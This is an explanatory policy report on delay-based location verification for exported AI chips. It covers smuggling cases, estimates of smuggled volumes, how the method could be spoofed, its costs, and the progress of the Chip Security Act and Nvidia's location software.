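# Location verification for AI chips as a way to enforce export controls

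## Why do the authorities lose track of exported AI chips?

Location verification for AI chips is a proposed way to enforce export controls, the US rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence first. It includes any method that lets an outside party check where a chip is without simply trusting its owner. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the best-known version in 2024. Location verification is meant to help US officials, who can approve or refuse a chip's export but afterwards depend on documents and occasional visits to learn where it went.

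### The controls and the agency that runs them

AI chips are high-performance processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install in data centres to train and run AI models. They carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can make them, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A country that cannot buy them therefore has trouble finding substitutes.

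In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most capable chips to China, and a year later it widened the rule. The controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for advanced AI models with military and civilian uses, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. It decides on licence applications, keeps a list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, and investigates violations. Its head, Kessler, told a House committee that the bureau's mission is to "safeguard the crown jewels of the American economy" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

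The US has changed which AI chips China may buy several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to review licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Trump had said that his October 2025 talks with President Xi did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation.

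The most recent change, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported chip is moved to an unauthorised place or user. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Straits Times (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026) expected the rule to hurt Chinese firms that train their models in countries like Malaysia and Thailand.

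### From Nvidia to the data centre

A few customers buy directly from Nvidia, but many more buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or buy through the wholesale trade, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes in some detail. Three large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) dominate that trade. They rarely deal with the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. A chip can pass through a builder, a distributor and a reseller, each in a different country, before anyone switches it on.

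Nvidia and the server builders are legally responsible for what a reseller does with their goods only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Under BIS guidance, exporters must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. But a plausible order from a respectable distributor gives no warning sign, and Nvidia has no general duty to find out who buys from the distributor's customers.

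US law also binds foreign resellers, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. But the Justice Department needs an indictment and an extradition to arrest anyone, and US officials will usually need Malaysia's help to read a Malaysian company's books or walk through its warehouse. As a result, BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

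Smugglers work in that stretch of the chain. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Chinese sellers have told reporters about shipments labelled as tea or toys. In a Houston case, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. In a Los Angeles case, the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States because exports to the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not require a licence at the time. Once chips reach China, the seller faces little further risk because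 Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

### How many chips

Later estimates build on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These figures come from running a simulation many times, with a random value for each uncertain input. The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send on part of the stock. As a rough check, the CNAS team searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. They calculated an implied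 stock of around 100,000 H100s, from data they call patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer and larger estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.) The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

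Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first started with publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of grey-market vendors in China by the likely volume per vendor, which gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

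The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, with bounds of 10% and 80%, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble the chip trade. In addition, Super Micro and Megaspeed, the two cases described below, account for about nine-tenths of the chips in known cases, and no court has yet established the quantity in either. The estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate because they are not independent. Epoch modelled its vendor calculation on CNAS's, and a third estimate, by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria (452,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025), used the CNAS number as its starting point.

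Customs data offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. National trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is hard to dismiss. Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. It could count only chips that the documents named. None of these totals should be read as a measurement of the smuggling trade, but together they make it very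 likely that the trade runs to hundreds of thousands of chips. They don't establish whether it is a minor source of chips for China or the main one.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, the Justice Department announced the largest prosecution to date in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecution's.

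Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers from Super Micro as if for the firm's own use. They also helped prepare false records to get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a firm figure for only some of the servers sent to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

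The group also prepared for inspections by having thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, set out where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real ones. Super Micro's own compliance team audited a warehouse in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' account of the indictment. The real machines had already left for China. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to some of the same dummies. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm during the inspection.

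Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. A week after the indictment, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to the case.

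Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has not faced charges of this kind, but it appears to have imported more chips than are at its sites. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 may be in China or in a warehouse, or the count may be wrong. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that US authorities are investigating, and that Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese companies from abroad. US rules generally allowed such rentals until the November 2026 rule, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes them.

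Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that during inspections Nvidia had the impression "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said he still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so, which under the knowledge standard can be true even if chips are being smuggled.

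### Why documents and visits scale badly

Checking documents is cheap, but documents are weak evidence of where chips actually are. Smugglers can forge invoices and hide behind layers of companies, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as useful mainly against evaders of low to moderate skill. They rate physical inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive because an inspector has to travel to the site, gain entry and compare serial numbers with a list of the chips that should be there. Often no such list exists. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not which chips it has now, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. An inspection also confirms only which chips are there on the day of the visit.

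BIS has few people for this work. Its export enforcement agents each handle an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, according to its budget request (BIS, 2025). Axios (2025) reported that in June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad to check on foreign companies, covering every kind of controlled product, not just chips. According to Mondaq, the number has since risen to 25, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise it above 65. The bureau has been growing for a decade, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that it spent its large budget increases in 2022 and 2023 mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for securing communications supply chains.

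The Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026. Prosecutors say that servers worth more than twice that amount left for China in a few weeks of spring 2025. For 2027 the administration has requested $450 million, with about $255 million going to enforcement, including the hiring of nearly 290 more agents, according to Torres Trade Law. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. More inspectors would catch more smugglers, but the number of chips abroad is also growing, and each additional inspection costs about as much as the last.

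### Checking the chip itself

Hiring more inspectors would not fix a basic weakness in checking serial numbers, which is that someone can move the sticker from a real server to a dummy. Modern AI chips allow a better test, called attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically. The manufacturer gives each chip a different secret key. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply that no other chip could produce, and the checker confirms the reply without learning the key. A dummy server would fail this test even if it carried a real server's sticker. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, says Nvidia's public documents show that the key is on the silicon itself, so extracting it would take highly specialised tools.

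Attestation establishes which chip is responding but not where it is. To locate the chip, the checker needs evidence that the owner cannot easily fake, and the two most familiar kinds, GPS signals and internet (IP) addresses, are poor. GPS signals are weak and often do not get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to spoof, because a transmitter near the receiver can imitate the satellites and produce any position the smuggler chooses. An IP address identifies a connection to a network, and databases that match addresses to cities rely largely on registration records and inference. Servers in a data centre commonly reach the internet through a shared gateway, so an outsider sees the gateway's address. An operator in China can also send all its traffic through a rented machine in Kuala Lumpur and appear to be there. However, relayed messages take longer to arrive, and Brass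 and Aarne based their proposal on that delay.

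## How can signal delay show where a chip is, and how reliable is it?

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly to a message must be close to the sender. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a procedure that uses this limit to enforce export controls. The procedure relies on trusted servers at known places, called landmark servers, and on modern AI chips' ability to prove their identity by attestation.

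A landmark server checks a chip's location by sending it an attestation challenge and measuring how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Each challenge is new, so the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance and send it from another location. The chip does not need an accurate clock because the landmark can do the timing.

Half the round-trip time gives the one-way time. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark is therefore

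D = 200 × T

where D is in kilometres and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. The chip takes a moment to compute its signature, and messages rarely travel in a straight line. Both effects lengthen T, so D is usually well above the true distance. A fast reply is evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply is weak evidence of anything, because the chip could be in the next building behind a congested connection, and it justifies only an inquiry.

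### Ruling out a country

Finding a chip that could be anywhere on Earth takes several landmarks. The signal delay to each landmark defines a circle on the map, and software estimates where in the overlap the chip is likely to be. Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is easier, and is usually all that export enforcement needs. One landmark is enough if D is smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory. Brass and Aarne think that locating chips anywhere on Earth needs more research, but that chip designers should probably add the easier check as soon as possible.

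Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real ping times to a landmark in Osaka. Suppose a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the one-way time is 4.665 ms. The chip can then be at most 933 km from Osaka, and a circle of that radius does not reach China. It does reach North Korea, but they consider it extremely unlikely that a chip on North Korea's poor connections could respond that fast. Now suppose the company resells the chip to a buyer who installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time rises to 24.24 ms and the maximum distance to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is less than 1,400 km from Osaka. That circle contains all of Japan and most of China, so the chip could be in either country. An official would still have grounds to ask why a chip registered in Tokyo responds so slowly.

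The formula assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space can carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the Tokyo reply could have come from up to about 1,400 km away, a range that includes part of China. A closer landmark would solve this problem. Tokyo is more than 1,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a landmark there could rule China out with any one-way time below 3 ms, whatever link the owner used. Without close landmarks, a check that assumes the faster speed would fail to clear many chips that are where they should be. Based on some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne guess that this could happen in more than half of cases.

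The margin for error is smallest near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, and light in fibre covers that distance in half a millisecond.

### Slow and crooked networks

Internet traffic often travels far from the shortest path because its route depends on commercial agreements between networks. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Under the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.

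An unsigned follow-up plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and explains how to cope with such networks. The landmarks start by timing messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these timings show how delay relates to distance in the region. Each landmark then measures the chip's delay repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay. The system flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days. Owners have to open their firewalls to the landmarks.

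According to the plan, academic researchers located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and did about as well in the United States using 450. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China. But calibration is less certain than the simple formula, because the plan's proposed curve holds for about 95% of past measurements, and an unusually fast connection could fall in the remaining 5%.

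### Ways to defeat the check

The simplest form of spoofing is to add delay, which can badly mislead a system that tries to locate a chip anywhere in the world. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected. Adding delay works much less well against a system that only tries to rule out China, because a slower reply enlarges the circle within which the chip could be, and the chip fails the check. Officials can set a time limit and treat every slower reply as unverified.

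Unusually fast links can make a chip seem nearer than its ordinary traffic would suggest. Brass and Aarne take private fibre seriously as a threat, but it cannot exceed the limit of 200 km per millisecond, which already assumes a straight fibre with no delays. It threatens systems that use tighter, calibrated limits. Only a faster medium could exceed the fibre limit, and converting the signal at each end would use up some of the time gained.

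An attacker could also take over a landmark and make it report false times. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Operators can harden the landmark servers, keep them out of countries where a hostile government could reach them, and combine the measurements in a way that tolerates a few false ones.

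Extracting a chip's key would do more damage than any of these. A machine in a permitted city could then use the key to answer for a chip in China, and all its response times would look right. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that the Nvidia security features that hold the key are not meant to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved engineering problems.

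How much this matters depends on the opponent. Brass and Aarne use three classes:

- Minimally adversarial owners, such as US technology companies, spend little on evasion and strongly fear discovery. Even an insecure check would deter them.
- Covertly adversarial owners, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but want to stay hidden. Brass and Aarne think the check would probably deter them too, because they would have to keep every measurement plausible all the time.
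- Openly adversarial owners, such as rogue states, have large resources and do not mind discovery. The check would raise their costs and occasionally catch them.

The prediction about shell companies matters most for smuggling, and it may be too optimistic, because a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment has little reason to fear discovery a month later.

Two further measures would make spoofing harder. One is a chip registry, a central record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. A smuggler would then have to make a chip appear to be at one particular site, not just somewhere outside China. The other is to place more landmarks near sites of concern, though this costs more and gives attackers more servers to target. Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* suggest a different kind of evidence,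 in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm one another's presence. To move one system unnoticed, someone would have to move the whole group.

### Tests on real chips

There is little public evidence from AI chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Transformer adds that it used Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, for its landmarks. Neither source names the team that ran it or gives its error in kilometres. The prototype is evidence that existing chips and rented servers can carry out the exchange, but it shows little about accuracy and nothing about resistance to a determined smuggler. Nvidia has since developed its own software that infers location from delays to Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

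Tee and Happel tested a possible defense against key extraction. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and their program turns these into a fingerprint. It has the chip's many processing units repeatedly add one to a shared counter as fast as they can, and records the order of their additions. That order differs from chip to chip. It also depends on a number, called a seed, that the checker supplies, so an owner cannot reuse an old fingerprint.

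They rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

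This result is promising, but the sample was very small. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes of temperature. Timing is a harder obstacle, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and the location check depends on milliseconds. An owner who made the program finish 1% sooner would gain 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km in each direction. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk. They tested whether the program could tell chips apart, but did not try to locate any.

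### Offline chips and remote customers

The check works only on a chip that is switched on and connected to a network. It cannot track chips on a ship or in a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald note, and much of the smuggling happens there. A buyer in China can also keep the chips from contacting any landmark.

In practice, the main sign of smuggling may be a missing reply rather than a slow one. A missing reply is informative only if somebody knows that the chip exists, who is responsible for it and when it should have reported, so the registry matters at least as much as precise timing. The follow-up plan would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip. Some lawful data centres keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for these instead.

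A chip can also stay where it should be and still serve a customer whom the controls are meant to restrict. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. More precise timing cannot distinguish these cases, so officials would have to check the cloud company's customers. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but this is less convincing against a system that only needs an occasional reply from each chip.

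### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, assuming several dozen landmarks at most. In a footnote, they tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 servers would cost about $0.4 million to $1.1 million over three years.

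Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate of under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the 2024 report, but it does not contain the annual figure. That figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. So the later estimate assumes more servers and a running cost per server about four to twelve times as high. The larger network may be meant to improve accuracy, since AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer does not explain the price, but suggests that using existing cloud servers could save money.

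Even $12.5 million is only about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. The server estimates do not cover a registry or the investigators who would have to follow up each failed check, and these may cost more than the servers.

### Pings, inspections and returned chips

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the most thorough recent assessment, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology conclude that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also find significant shortcomings that limit its net value and that they think have received too little attention. Two of these, as relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), are that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best,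 so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and that it cannot show who is using a chip.

The CSET team judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed. The team then compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating the cost of each and how many diverted chips officials would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Within the limits of a model, this strongly supports using pings as the routine check. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers the check would deter.

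Avellar and Grunewald also rate delay-based checks as highly effective, and as less invasive than a visit. They give the same effectiveness rating to random return requests, which CSET's test appears to exclude. BIS would pick chips from a registry and order their owners to send them within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby US embassy or trade office, where officials would examine them and send them back. If an owner had diverted 10% of a large stock, 30 random requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden on owners would be modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

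Officials can physically handle returned chips, and the method also works for chips that are never online. But CSET found that mail-in inspections fell short on security. A chip can cross a border in less than 48 hours, and a smuggler can put a genuine chip's serial number on another one. Avellar and Grunewald would reduce these risks, at some expense, by requiring established couriers and training embassy staff to spot altered chips. They rate video inspections lower, partly because AI can now generate fake live video of a data centre.

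Both teams would combine methods, using frequent pings to flag suspicious chips and inspectors to follow up. An inspector who finds a chip powered on can also request attestation from it on the spot. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first. BIS could then require the ones that work. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that an outside operator certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, because a chip designer that ran them would be checking up on its own customers.

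## Have the US government and Nvidia adopted it?

Since May 2025, Congress has been considering a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, but it had not enacted the bill by 5 December 2026. BIS has relied on tighter licensing instead. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some of its foreign customers to use location software, though no law yet requires it.

### The Chip Security Act

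Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House as H.R. 3447, with seven cosponsors from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip sent abroad. Companies would verify location through a "chip security mechanism", the bill's term for a software, firmware, hardware or physical safeguard.

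Commerce would also have had a year to study stronger safeguards, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. If the Secretary of Commerce found any of these appropriate, the department would have had to require them within another two years. This provision could have led to a kill switch, a feature that lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, though the text did not mention one.

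The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from July 2025, dropped both of those items from the study and extended the first deadline to one year. It also listed acceptable mechanisms, including pings, site audits and certificates from US companies. But the main duty still called for mechanisms that "implement location verification", so it was unclear whether a company's certificate would be enough.

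The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 no longer has that phrase in its main requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new wording, which requires each exported chip to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it. Pings are one of about four options, and Commerce chooses among them. The Congressional Budget Office interprets the bill the same way in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), listing on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. (An attestation here is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a chip's cryptographic reply.) Commerce could therefore carry out the act with audits and company statements alone.

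In June 2026 Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment differs from the original bill on almost every point that matters to chip companies.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers in listed export control categories | Similar categories, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
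| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year, with a study due after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Main duty | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip has moved, changed user or suffered tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations |
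| Kill switches | No mention, but Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rules would unduly burden US competitiveness, among other conditions |

The June amendment could weaken enforcement by letting Commerce decide whether to require reports on chips that a mechanism fails to clear. Under the committee's version, Commerce had to require these reports, after allowing reasonable time for repairs, which would have alerted BIS to chips that weren't responding. A chip registry is optional in every version, though Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that it should be compulsory.

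The clause on kill switches only prevents the act from being read as an order to require them. It does not ban them, and a neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The act also would not order location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so any pings would have to work through software or firmware.

Rehman also points out that the audits must be "periodic" but need not be unannounced, which could give owners time to move or disguise equipment. The Super Micro case supports this objection, since prosecutors say brokers relabelled dummy servers the day before an inspection.

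Attestations are meant for owners the government already trusts. A company headquartered in the United States could use them if it kept secure control of its chips from operation to disposal, as could other companies Commerce considered reliable. Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might require pings from a little-known Malaysian buyer but not from an American cloud company. This would concentrate the checks where smuggling is more likely, although foreign companies may resent the difference.

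### Its progress through Congress

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. Committees sometimes hold a voice vote on one step and a recorded vote on another, which may explain the difference. Both accounts report bipartisan support.

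The sponsors have tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Huizenga drafted an amendment to do this in August 2025, but the act did not become law that year. He tried again with his June 2026 amendment. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own.

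The outcome now depends largely on the Senate. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, reported on 15 July that the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in sales of AI chips to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment. On 14 July, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war.

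Four months later, the three bills were still only being considered for inclusion in the Senate text. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time. His support matters because his committee oversees export controls. At a hearing that day, he said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Rehman wrote in November that the final text of the defence bill was due in December. Even if that text includes the act, both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it.

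The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by mid-July. Huizenga said in March that his bill benefited from the administration's "technical assistance", but agencies often help draft bills they have not endorsed.

### What the executive branch has done

The administration had already taken up the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure that chips were not in countries of concern. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said that the Chip Security Act advances the plan "by implementing location verification" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). But the plan only recommended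 exploring the method, and the Foreign Affairs Committee's bill would let Commerce choose another one.

Commerce has since acted mainly through licences, most recently for exports to the five countries in its November 2026 rule. BIS reviews licence applications before the chips leave, but it can attach conditions to licences, so it could probably require location checks for many of these exports without waiting for Congress. The Senate Banking Committee may soon question the department about its approach. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

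The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the committee's version of the act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The new employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That budget seems too small to also cover a government network of landmark servers, which by the higher estimates could cost $12 million in a single year. Companies or outside operators would presumably have to run most of the checks.

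US investigators already use another kind of location check. In August 2025, Reuters reported that investigators had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they thought were likely to be diverted to China, including servers from Dell and Super Micro. Unlike a ping, a tracker can follow a box through a port or warehouse. But investigators must already suspect the shipment, and smugglers can search for the device and remove it. Trackers can help build a criminal case against a particular group, but they cannot show where hundreds of thousands of installed chips are.

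### How Nvidia changed its position

In August 2025, after China accused it of putting hidden controls in its chips, Nvidia published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* The company wrote that its chips did not have such features and should not have them. It did not regard optional software under the user's control as a backdoor, which left room for a location check that customers could choose to install.

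Nvidia announced software of this kind in December 2025, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, assesses location from server telemetry (data the servers send about themselves) and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for customers to manage their equipment. By May 2026, Nvidia was advertising a world map of a customer's chips, warnings about faulty systems and cryptographic checks of the chips' integrity, as Martin (2026) describes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

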